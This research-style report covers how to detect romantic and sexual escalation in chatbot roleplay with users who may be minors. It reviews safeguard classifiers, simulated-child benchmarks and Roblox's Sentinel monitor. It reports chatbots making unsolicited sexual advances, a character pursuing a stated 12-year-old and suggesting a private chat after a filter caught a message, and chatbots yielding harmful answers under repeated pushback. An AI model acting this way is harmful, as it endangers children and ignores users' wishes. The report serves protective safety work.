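An operator can't tell from an age estimate whether a story has become unsuitable for the user. This requires a second detector that tracks romantic and sexual content over the course of the conversation. Grooming detectors are the obvious starting point, but roleplay differs from a grooming chat, so the detector needs different input and should look for different signs.

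### What carries over from grooming

The methods of grooming research apply better to chatbot roleplay than its trained models do, because those models are built to detect a predatory adult. Running totals, turn-level labels and warning latency are useful in any conversation where content builds up.

Either side of a roleplay can escalate. Among the 16 adults interviewed for *Beyond Her*, one repeatedly started sexual conversations, while another reported that characters sometimes became suggestive when the user wasn't looking for that. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) analyzed 800 app store reviews that reported unsolicited sexual advances by the companion chatbot Replika, though complaints can't show how common the behavior is. A detector that analyzes both sides' messages could record who first introduced more sexual content at each step. If the chatbot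 usually escalates first, the operator can correct it without deciding anything about the user.

A grooming detector can ignore whether the child agreed, because a child's agreement makes no difference. A detector for chatbot roleplay also has to handle adults, whose wishes do matter. An adult may have chosen a romance and want the content to become more sexual, but one who keeps changing the subject has not agreed to that. If the user is a minor, the detector has to disregard the user's wishes.

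Roleplay text is also harder to parse. A single message may contain narration, a character's speech and an out-of-character aside from the user. The speech may be innocent while the narration around it is romantic. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chats between people on a gaming platform, describes roleplays that gradually became explicit, often through innuendo that made sense only in context. A classifier that gives the whole message one label may miss these cues, so labeling the narration, speech and asides separately would help.

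The operator controls the chatbot, so when the chatbot is the one escalating, the operator can detect this before the user sees the reply. The operator can check a draft and have the model write another if the draft would make the story more sexual.

### Choosing what to judge

A detector can give its verdict on anything from one message to the entire conversation, and each choice leaves something out.

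| Unit | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| User message | What the user asks for | Escalation by the chatbot |
| Chatbot reply | Text the operator can still change | Whether the user invited it |
| Exchange | Which side took the latest step | Steps too small to notice |
| Window of recent turns | The current tone and pace | Age cues from before the window |
| Whole conversation | All the cues and the full rise | Where the rise began, if the verdict is a single yes or no |

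In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) studied what 3,363 young people typed into chatbot apps on devices with parental monitoring software. A language model labeled each day of a user's messages in one app as a single record. It detected sexual roleplay in 15% of these records and romantic roleplay in 8%. Families who install monitoring software may not be typical, but the figures suggest that the problem isn't rare. Labeling a whole day at once avoids cutting a long conversation at arbitrary points, but it can't show whether a story started out sexual or became so. The records also leave out the chatbot's replies, so they can't show who escalated.

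Safeguard models are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Several accept a whole conversation without necessarily judging it as a whole. The Llama Guard prompt in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains the conversation and an instruction to assess only the last message. The earlier turns can help the model interpret that message, but if the message is a mild compliment, "safe" is still the correct label for it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard also accepts several turns and rates the user's message and the chatbot's response separately.

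Their training has a similar emphasis. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the English data included Llama models' replies to prompts from a public dataset for training assistants, and the data in other languages were single-turn and multi-turn conversations between people and AI. Such examples teach a model to recognize a harmful message in context, which is a different skill from noticing that 200 acceptable messages have all been leading in one direction.

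Two safeguard models, a small version of Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, were among the models that did so well on the full transcripts of Mishra and colleagues. On 972 other conversations, with attacks written by people, Llama Guard's AUC fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997. These conversations had only three user messages each, and the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections, so even the higher score is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a long roleplay.

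Operators can also write their own policy for a model to apply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that takes a written policy and content, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. An operator could give it a transcript and a policy about escalation. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made policies for this model in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists romantic or violent roleplay as one of the six areas they cover. Long combined policies are risky, however. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger version an accuracy of 46.3% when it has to apply several policies at once, so it is probably better to ask such a model one narrow question at a time.

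### Detectors tested on chatbot dialogue

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAUGE, a detector for replies that deepen a young user's distress without any toxic language. At each step of a reply, the language model already calculates a probability for every token that could come next. GAUGE looks up the probabilities of words from a dictionary of emotions, including words that never appear in the reply, and averages their logarithms into a list of numbers, z.

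Beforehand, GAUGE learns a list of weights, λ, from labeled dialogues. Each harmful dialogue pulls the weights toward its own z and each safe one pushes them away. The main score for a new reply is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(λ, z) = (λ · z) / (|λ| |z|)

The score approaches 1 when the reply's emotional profile resembles that of the harmful examples. Calculating it adds only 2% to 3% to the running time, but requires the model's internal probabilities, which operators who rent a model from another company may not be able to access.

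On dialogues whose harm mostly depends on context, GAUGE had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for an instruction telling the model to refuse. The F1 scores are less encouraging, because GAUGE's best was 0.64 and HateBERT, an older abuse detector that ranked the dialogues hardly better than chance, got 0.63. A program that flagged every dialogue would also get about 0.63 if slightly under half of them were harmful.

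GAUGE did far better than Llama Guard 3 on MinorBench, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse when a child makes them. GAUGE let through 18 of 299, and Llama Guard 3 let through 291. But MinorBench contains only requests that should be refused, so it can't measure how many acceptable ones a detector would block.

GAUGE measures the emotional pull of a single reply, so it might well miss a cheerful flirtation, which contains little distress. Park and colleagues warn that it could also score a sympathetic answer to an unhappy user as harmful because the answer contains so many negative words. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) follows emotions turn by turn in real companion chats, but this is also a limited way to detect sexualized drift, because attachment can grow without any sexual content.

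Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, come closer to the right content. They collected 344 conversations with chatbots from 11 teenagers and four young adults, with parental consent for the minors. They divided these into 3,999 exchanges and added 8,450 written by language models. The labels cover 19 kinds of sexual or intimate boundary violation. Some separate a chatbot that introduces a sexual undertone unprompted from one that escalates in response to the user, which is the distinction a roleplay operator needs.

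They trained a safeguard model, also called YouthSafe, on most of this material and tested it on 2,921 exchanges, 1,852 of them risky.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Aegis, given the new risk categories | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| YouthSafe | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Part of the gap arises because the general-purpose filters were designed to detect conventional harms, while the benchmark also counts bad advice and undue influence. In assigning exchanges to the sexual category, YouthSafe had an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for Aegis, the model it was built from.

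YouthSafe's precision of 0.88 depends on a test set in which nearly two thirds of the exchanges were risky. The published rates imply that it flagged about 224 of the 1,069 safe exchanges, or 21%. At that rate, an innocent story of 200 exchanges would get about 40 flags. Some of the false alarms in the test came from fictional killers with film-style dialogue. Yu and colleagues also note that their evaluation ignores earlier dialogue and may miss risks that emerge over several turns. YouthSafe is therefore best used to supply scores for a running total, which would have to allow for its high rate of false alarms.

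A third approach studies the path a conversation takes and ignores its content. An embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point, with messages of similar wording or meaning close together. The conversation's path is the series of these points. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measured features of this path, such as its length, its speed and how long it kept moving in one direction, in 7,525 automated attempts to get forbidden answers from four chatbots. It also trained simple classifiers to predict which attempts would succeed.

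The classifiers initially reached an AUC of 0.99, almost entirely because they could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones by length. Failed attempts always ran to the limit of eight exchanges, whereas successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. When the researchers kept only the first six exchanges of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With two exchanges, it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4's AUC had fallen to 0.49 by four exchanges.

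This is some evidence that the direction of a conversation gives early warning when its content doesn't. But every conversation in the experiment was an attack, so it didn't test whether the classifiers could distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. Roleplay stories also change direction by design, and a shift toward a shipwreck may look much like a shift toward a courtship.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) presents a system that estimates how many turns remain before a violation. It anticipated 88.3% of violations across seven categories of risk. For roleplay, a forecast would be more useful than a judgment on the conversation so far, because a storyteller with twenty turns to spare can change course unobtrusively. However, the 88.3% is a form of recall, so it doesn't account for false alarms, and a system that raised them often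 would be of little use even if it anticipated most violations.

### The missing test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to test a detector of sexualized drift on long chatbot roleplays, and the drift itself is poorly measured.

The closest attempt is the second part of *Beyond Her*, in which 102 adults talked to characters for a week on a platform built for the research. Moderation software checked 17,305 exchanges and flagged only 23 for sexual content, with no significant trend over the seven days. The day's first flag, for any category, came on average 13% to 46% of the way through the conversation, and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. The researchers conclude that risk tends to emerge after a relationship has built up.

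The positions of the flags don't show this, because flags scattered at random would look similar. Two random flags would fall, on average, a third and two thirds of the way through a conversation. Also, most of the flags were for violence or harassment. Since the software classified each exchange separately, it could have missed a mild romance entirely.

Other evidence is mixed. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 conversations from 2023. Moderation software flagged 4.03% of users' first messages and 3.25% of later ones. People who want something objectionable often ask for it at once, and a per-message filter is well suited to catching such requests. But these users were trying out models and sent fewer than two messages per conversation on average, which leaves little room for drift. *Characterizing Delusional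 Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of 391,562 messages, found that declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Affection may have grown over the course of these conversations, or people may have kept talking because the chatbot was affectionate.

A direct test would need long roleplays by consenting adults, with every turn graded for sexual content and a record of who introduced it. It would also need equally long stories that stayed nonsexual, so that a detector couldn't succeed by measuring length. The grades could be adapted from *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025), which scores chatbots' replies to roleplay requests from 0 to 4. A 2 is romance with minimal physical contact, a 3 adds sexual undertones, and a 4 is direct or strongly implied sexual activity. The two lowest grades describe refusals, so a drift detector could redefine them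 as no romance and mild affection.

### A joint rule for age and content

With such a scale, an operator can combine the two estimates. Let pₜ be the current probability that the user is a minor, and let cₜ be the content level over recent turns, smoothed so that one misread message has little effect. The simplest joint score is their product:

Rₜ = pₜ × cₜ

More serious content triggers the alarm at a lower probability that the user is a minor. With an alarm threshold of 1, explicit content triggers it at 25%, while a chaste romance rated level 2 requires 50%. If 5% of users are minors, an adult who gives no age cues scores only 0.2 even in an explicit story, so the operator does not intervene. A minor who gives no cues in the same story also scores 0.2, and no way of combining the estimates can distinguish the two users.

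The table follows an invented conversation. The last column multiplies the current age estimate by the highest content level so far.

| Turn | What changes | Probability of a minor | Content level | Current score | Score after a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nothing yet | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | A weak age cue | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | A romance begins | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 260 | The content rises | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
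| 320 | The adventure resumes | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 350 | A strong age cue | 70% | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

A content detector with its threshold at level 3 would flag this conversation at turn 260, but it would also flag every adult romance that went this far. An age detector with its threshold at 50% would flag the conversation at turn 350 regardless of what the story was about, so it would also flag a teenager's harmless adventure.

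The current score also fails, because the two kinds of evidence never coincide. The romance is over by the time the strong age cue arrives, so the product at turn 350 is zero. But the user was the same age at turn 260. A late age cue changes the meaning of everything that came before it, which is why the rule has to use the highest earlier content level:

Rₜ = pₜ × max(c₁, …, cₜ)

The stored maximum should only prompt the second look, because a single mistaken content grade would otherwise count against the user for the rest of the conversation. The detector should reread both the scene and the earlier age cues, since a remark about double science may be easier to interpret once the user has mentioned a birthday. The operator therefore has to keep the text, or at least the relevant scenes, after it has left the chatbot's context window. The second look comes too late for replies the user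 has already read, but it can keep the story from returning to the romance.

The detector should score character age separately from user age, and evidence that the user is an adult must not lower the probability that a character is a minor. It should estimate that probability for each scene, because a character may be an adult in one chapter and a child in a flashback, and multiply it by the content level involving that character in the same scene. If the plot later reveals that a character was younger than the description implied, the detector should recheck the earlier scenes.

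The age estimate should not use the content level. A rule that raised the estimated probability of a minor whenever a story became romantic would bring back the false alarms that the joint rule is meant to prevent. Maheux and colleagues found that romantic and sexual roleplay was relatively more common among the younger users in the records they studied, but their study included no adults, so it cannot show whether such roleplay is more common among minors than adults.

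Doing the multiplication in ordinary software is also safer than describing the whole rule to a language model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations with written safety policies. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules depended on others, such as when a fact turned permitted content into a violation. Those policies contained about 20 rules each, so one rule about age and content should be much easier. Still, asking two separate questions and multiplying the answers gives the operator a result that a person can check.

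### Responses short of a ban

When a score rises gradually, the response can escalate gradually too. The levels below are illustrative, and an operator would have to set them from data.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs an adult | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the story elsewhere | Joint score of about 0.5 | A slower or cooler plot | The romance may return |
| End the romance | Joint score of about 1 | The story they wanted | The refusal may upset the user |
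| Ask about age | Age is uncertain and would change the decision | An interruption | The answer may be false |
| Human review | High score, or a character who may be a child | Loss of privacy | Slow, and hard to do at scale |

In the airship story, the probability that the user is a minor is about 25%, given the lesson and the phone rule and assuming the two cues are independent. The courtship is at level 2, so the score is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. That is far too low to justify locking the account, but high enough to justify steering the story away from the courtship, for example by having the navigator spot a sail on the horizon. This would return a child to the adventure and take very little away from an adult.

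The software can steer the story by adding an instruction to the text it gives the model for any reply. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots with and without a prompt for teenage users, which told the chatbots to avoid romantic roleplay, among other things. Its 32,555 simulated conversations were about dangers such as self-harm, bad medical advice and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, so they don't show whether such an instruction still works after a romance has developed for 200 turns.

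The chatbot must end the romance unmistakably, but it can do so without leaving the story. The scoring guide in *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models keep to their assigned roles, gives a model full marks for toning down or pausing a scene as soon as the player signals discomfort, while staying lightly in character. It marks the model down for a generic policy lecture where a short pause would do. In *Beyond Her*, characters turned down explicit requests with humor or a firm boundary, but users' moods sometimes still dropped. A drop in mood is acceptable if the user is a child, but it is also a reason not to end romances on weak evidence.

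Asking users their age works best outside the story. When one researcher asked a chatbot how old it was, the dialogue quickly took on intimate undertones (Kieserman et al.). A question in a character's voice could likewise become part of the flirtation, and the user might answer for their character. A plain question from the app avoids both problems. A user who claims to be an adult may be lying, so the answer should count as one more age cue rather than override the others.

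Human review suits cases where either a false alarm or a missed detection would be serious, such as a story that may involve a child character. The reviewer needs the scene, the age cues and the turns where each cue appeared, because with only a score they would have to read the entire conversation.

A successful intervention lowers the content level, as when the navigator spots the sail, so a detector that looked only at recent turns would lift the instruction too soon. The romance could then start again, and the cycle could repeat for as long as the story lasted. The operator should keep the instruction in force until new evidence makes it less likely that the user is a minor. The operator should also record whether the user or the chatbot tries to bring the romance back, because if the chatbot does, the instruction isn't working.

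## Tests in which a simulated minor talks to a chatbot

Safeguards that seem well designed may still fail when a child uses the chatbot. Researchers can't ethically put real children into conversations that may turn sexual, so they use stand-ins. In some tests a language model writes the child's messages, and in others an adult writes them from an account opened with a child's date of birth.

When a model plays the child, researchers can run thousands of conversations. They can also copy a conversation at any point and continue each copy differently, which shows how much one message matters. But they usually reach the chatbot's model through a developer API, so they may bypass the app's age checks, filters and parental alerts. An adult who plays the child through an account tests the service the public uses and can return to it for days, but has only a few accounts and can't rewind a live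 chat to try another reply.

Neither kind of test can show drift unless someone grades the replies in order.

### A language model plays the child

Many child-safety benchmarks can't measure how a chatbot's behavior changes over a conversation. *SAFE-Teen*, the study of 18 chatbots mentioned earlier, compares itself with six other evaluations, four of which don't score full conversations. Those four include MinorBench, the set of refusal tests, and SproutBench, which has 1,283 test items. Some mental health benchmarks supply a fixed conversation history but grade only the next reply, so the chatbot's replies never affect what the user writes.

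*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, which tests how models answer children aged 7 to 11. In its single-prompt part, 13 models answered 500 questions under three conditions. The first gave no sign of the user's age, and the second added wording that suggested a child. The third told the model the age range but added no cues to the question itself. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, clarity for a child and emotional support.

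Wording that hinted at the user's age raised the average score by 0.89 points, and stating the age range raised it by 1.67. Cues alone therefore gave the models about half the benefit of being told the age range, without a separate detector. But the cues did less to prevent harm, reducing the share of answers that escalated inappropriately or helped with something unsafe only from 13.5% to 10.2%.

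In the conversation part, Google's Gemma 4 played the child for five exchanges in each of 100 scenarios, ten of them about sexual content and boundaries. Each scenario gave the child a goal, such as asking innocent follow-up questions that gradually push the chatbot toward an explanation unsuitable for the child's age. Three people rated 100 of the simulated child's questions and found 70% clearly childlike, 26% childlike with minor problems and 4% not childlike. These ratings reflect how the raters think children write, which may differ from how children actually write to chatbots.

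Arif and colleagues fitted a straight line to the five scores in each conversation. A slope of 0.2 means quality fell by 0.2 points per exchange, or 0.8 points between the first reply and the fifth. The table shows slopes for six of the 12 models in this part, with averages calculated from the published figures for all 12.

| Decline in quality per exchange | All topics, age not stated | Sexual topics, age not stated | All topics, age stated | Sexual topics, age stated |
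|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Average of 12 models | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Quality fell about twice as fast on sexual topics as it did overall. When the models knew the child's age, sexual topics had the steepest average decline of the ten categories. Some models seemed stable overall but declined on sexual topics. Gemini's score on these topics fell by about one point over the conversation, compared with 0.16 points across all topics.

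These slopes don't show that the replies became more sexual. The grading rules mark down refusals that offer no explanation or support, and Arif and colleagues attribute most of the overall decline to generic refusals and a loss of warmth, especially in the Llama models. The child's later questions were also designed to be harder, so scores may have fallen more because of the questions than because of the conversation's length. Asking the fifth question first in some conversations would help separate these effects. Each model had only ten conversations about sexual topics, so the figures for individual models are rough.

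The study's other measure, the largest drop after the first reply, reached 0.96 points for the worst model. That figure exaggerates decline because it uses only the lowest of the four later scores. If the five scores varied at random, there would be an 80% chance that at least one later score was lower than the first.

Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell. An operator who identifies a minor at the start therefore still has to monitor the rest of the conversation.

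### Copying a conversation to test one reply

*SAFE-Teen* used longer conversations, of up to 20 exchanges, and better controls. Twelve clinicians contributed to the design, which started from 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. A language model wrote the teenager's messages and adapted them to the chatbot's replies. At a chosen point, such as the chatbot's first refusal, the researchers' software copied the conversation. The simulated teenager accepted the refusal in one copy and pushed back in another. Because the copies had the same history, a consistent difference between them must come from the teenager's response.

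The chatbots became less safe when the simulated teenager pushed back. Without a prompt about teenage users, failures rose by about 12 percentage points on mental health diagnosis and on substance misuse. Failures on emotional dependence rose by about 9 points after pushback and by 18 points after the teenager turned down outside help. Researchers could test drift in roleplay the same way. They could copy a story at turn 200, have the user welcome a compliment in one copy and change the subject in the other, and measure how often the chatbot returned to the romance in each.

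Only one of the study's 22 criteria concerned a romantic or sexual relationship with the user. The chatbots failed it in 26% of the cases where it applied, and in 5% when they had the prompt for teenage users. The drop is encouraging for age detection because it suggests that a chatbot would often behave better if it knew the user was a teenager. But the prompt also told the chatbots to avoid romantic roleplay, so the improvement may come more from that instruction than from knowing the user's age.

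The failure rates look high partly because of how the researchers counted. They counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any copy of the conversation. By that count, the overall failure rate without the prompt was 43.3%. The rate was about 20% to 24% in the comparison between accepting and declining help.

The main results pool whole conversations, but the grading model cited the messages behind each verdict, so a reader can locate a failure. In one published example, a chatbot repeatedly declined to tell a simulated 14-year-old that it loved them. In its sixth reply it said it did, while making clear that it was pretending, and by its tenth it no longer presented the statement as pretend. A filter for sexual content would probably not have flagged any of the messages.

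The researchers also examined the reasoning that nine chatbots recorded before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the chatbot missed the risk in its reasoning, and only slightly less often, 58%, when it mentioned the risk without a complete plan for handling it. With a complete plan, 14% of replies failed. The cases with missed risks may have been harder, but the drop from 58% to 14% suggests that a warning to the chatbot should come with specific instructions.

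Other parts of the method are less certain. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked the messages. The grading model agreed with the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, though most of that agreement was about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies that both had graded, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

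### Adults with a child's account

In 2025, two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI with accounts registered to children. *SAFE-Teen* gives the registered ages as 12 to 15 and notes that some characters encouraged the supposed children to hide relationships or medical decisions from their parents. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a conversation in which an adult character kept pursuing a sexual encounter after the tester gave their age as 12. After the platform filtered one of its messages, the character urged the tester to move to a private chat.

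The main problem in that conversation was that the service didn't act on the evidence it had. The tester had stated an age and a filter had caught a message, but the character continued. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a plain statement of age puts the probability that the user is a minor at about 96%. Even if the content had only sexual undertones, at level 3, the joint score would be about 2.9, nearly three times the alarm threshold. The case shows that a service can catch a message and still fail to act on the conversation. It can't show how often this happened, and child safety groups have reason to publicize their worst examples.

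Kieserman and colleagues note that in late October 2025, after the test, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18. Brinsa adds that it has barred them from open-ended chats for about a year. The 2025 test is therefore weak evidence of what a user who gives their age as 12 would encounter there now. The test accounts did not cover the separate case of a minor who registers as an adult.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, tests many chatbots. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), a statement to the US Senate, lists sexual content among the risks that the organization examines using accounts modeled on teenagers. Its *AI Companions Decoded* rated companion chatbots an unacceptable risk for minors. In an earlier assessment of ChatGPT, the organization concluded that AI becomes less safe as conversations go on, although the assessment's summary gives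 no rate of decline.

The most informative of these tests for this report is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, before OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026. They ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch, which let them look for changes that came with the new version. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total.

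ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person. OpenAI's rules for teenage users also prohibit romantic language and first-person sexual roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. Explicit requests are easier to refuse because the sexual content is in the request itself, so this result doesn't show how ChatGPT would handle a courtship that developed over hundreds of turns.

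The testers also told ChatGPT that they were 13 while using accounts registered to adults. The chatbot acknowledged this, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version over many days of testing. Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI's age model also considers other signals, including activity times and usage patterns. The testers were presumably adults using the accounts at work, so these signals may have pointed to an adult. A real 13-year-old's account might have switched, but the result suggests that a plain statement of age isn't always enough.

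Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the assessment and defended its process for linking parents' accounts. Common Sense Media's testing institute takes funding from the industry, including makers of some products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence.

Common Sense Media's *Claude* assesses Anthropic's chatbot, whose terms require users to be adults. Claude often asked for the user's age before discussing relationships or sexual content, and it could use earlier parts of the conversation to decide whether to ask. When testers avoided the question, it assumed they were teenagers. It also redirected conversations that became romantic. But similar prompts didn't always lead to an age check, and a suspicion that the user was a minor didn't carry over to the next chat. The models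 tested were Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, so newer ones may behave differently.

In these tests, ChatGPT and Claude could both respond to an age cue in the current conversation, but neither reliably carried it over to later conversations.

### Why the harmful share doubled

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, tested ChatGPT from October 13 to 16, 2026. According to Brinsa, it used four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, each linked to a parent's account. The researchers asked 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for each one. The questions covered eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, but not sexual content.

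The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then returned to the 71 safe answers and kept asking for up to 20 minutes each, which raised the number of tests with a harmful answer to 98, or 82%. The second figure is the share of tests with at least one harmful answer, so further asking could only raise it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) instead describes the increase as a doubling in the share of harmful responses.

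The rise in harmful answers could have come from repeated attempts alone, without ChatGPT becoming any less safe as the conversation continued. Of the 71 answers that were safe at first, 49 (69%) led to a harmful one later. If every further reply had the same 41% chance of being harmful as the first, two more replies would produce a harmful answer in about 65% of cases, and three in about 79%. But the 71 remaining questions were probably the ones ChatGPT handled best, so 41% may be too high a rate to assume for them. A count of harmful replies at each step would help show whether ChatGPT became less safe.

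The follow-up questions were also deliberately persuasive, so the 82% measures how ChatGPT responded to pressure rather than how often an ordinary teenager would get a harmful answer. When OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe, which favored ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

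The same group had tested ChatGPT in 2025. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes three accounts posing as 13-year-olds, with 20 prompts each and conversations of up to two hours. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) adds that the researchers repeated their questions on a large scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. These conversations were longer, but they again dealt with self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. How a chatbot answers a dangerous question may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a romance, where there may be no single request to refuse.

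### What users report without a tester

Testers may steer a chatbot toward the failure they are looking for. The Character.AI study by Kieserman and colleagues avoids that problem because it uses Reddit posts that users wrote for one another. Some users complained that characters turned stories romantic or sexual without being asked. The posts suggest that this could happen suddenly. One user wanted a slow romance, but the character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Another shared an exchange containing coercive sexual behavior, with a warning that it might distress readers.

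These posts support the claim that chatbots can escalate without a tester's pressure, but they can't show how often this happens. The researchers read 2,078 posts, of which 830 came from a collection about compulsive use, so heavy users are probably overrepresented. They coded the posts to capture the range of experiences rather than their frequency. The posts predate 2025 because the data source withheld the most recent months, so they describe Character.AI before its ban on minors.

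Some posters may have been minors. Several described skipping classes or neglecting homework because of the chatbot. Kieserman and colleagues treat this as a sign of young users but did not try to identify anyone. University students also have classes and homework, so such remarks don't establish that the writer is a minor, whether they appear in a Reddit post or a roleplay.

A story that seems to drift into romance by itself may instead be following the character description its creator wrote. Some descriptions set up an ordinary family relationship but included sexually charged details, and others established intimacy between an adult and a minor. Creators can put such details in fields that the user may never read closely, so a detector should check the description before attributing the escalation to the user or the chatbot.

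The language of some of these designs also resembles grooming. Among the popular characters, 18% had an obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment, often to the user. A detector trained to recognize claims of an exclusive bond could flag such a character in its first message, even if the user were an adult who had chosen that kind of story. The platform's checks on descriptions seemed much simpler. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that it used a basic keyword filter, but they also found a character described as a pedophile, which was still available several months after they reported it.

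### Five exchanges and five hundred

In the airship story, the first age cue, a remark about double science, comes at turn 20, the second comes at turn 150, and the first compliments come by turn 240. A KIDBench conversation ends at turn 10, before any of these. The longest conversations in *SAFE-Teen* end at turn 40, so they would include the first cue but none of the courtship. *SAFE-Teen* acknowledges that its test doesn't capture long-term use.

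Short tests can still identify chatbots that fail quickly, and some of the failures that users describe are quick. But they can't show that a chatbot will stay safe in a longer conversation. Suppose each reply has a 0.5% chance of starting a romance with a minor. The chatbot would avoid this for 20 replies about 90% of the time, but for 200 replies only about 37% of the time. A chatbot that rarely fails in a 20-exchange test can therefore fail often in long roleplays, even if its chance of failing per reply never rises.

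Longer simulations would be cheap to run, but their results would be harder to trust. A simulated child needs only a few plausible questions for five exchanges, but over 500 it would also have to lose interest, change the subject and come back after school. If it never got bored or logged off, it might keep a romance going long after a real child would have left. A simulated child that mentioned school in every scene would make age detection too easy. To check for both problems, researchers could compare how often simulated children and real children of known age leave a chat or mention school, using records of the real children's chats that contain no sexual content.

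## What deployed monitoring systems do

Companies that run chat services can study long conversations between real users, so they don't need to simulate children. The best-documented system for detecting harm that develops gradually is Sentinel, which monitors text chat between people on Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users. Chatbot companies publish less about their monitoring, and most of what they publish concerns the user's age.

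### How Sentinel works

Roblox has used Sentinel since late 2024 and published the code in 2025. Roblox puts its traffic at about 111 million users and 6.1 billion chat messages a day. A filter blocks messages that look harmful by themselves, while Sentinel looks for signs of grooming across a user's recent messages:

1. Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots.
2. An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that similar messages get similar lists.
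3. Sentinel compares each list with two indexes of stored examples. The benign index holds chat by users with long, clean records. The harmful index holds 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment.
4. Each message gets a score, which is higher if the message is closer to the harmful examples than to the benign ones.
5. Sentinel combines the user's recent scores into one number. By default this is their skewness, a measure of how lopsided the scores are.
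6. If the pattern looks dangerous, trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate and decide whether to act.

The analysts' decisions also supply new examples for the indexes, so Sentinel can keep up with changes in language. Roblox's examples are recent and come from its own users, so they avoid some weaknesses of the Perverted-Justice archive, whose chats are old and feature decoys. The benign index also contains the platform's slang.

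ROOST, a group that distributes open safety tools, explains that other companies can use the code but have to supply their own examples. A chatbot operator would need a collection of roleplays that reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and there appears to be no public one. The operator would also have to score the chatbot's side of the conversation.

### What skewness measures

Roblox chose skewness because people who groom children often hide a few risky messages among many harmless ones, and an average would bury them. The textbook formula is

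skewness = average of (s − m)³ / d³

Here s is a message's score, m is the average score, and d is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. Cubing keeps each deviation's sign and gives large deviations far more weight than small ones, so a few very high scores make the result strongly positive.

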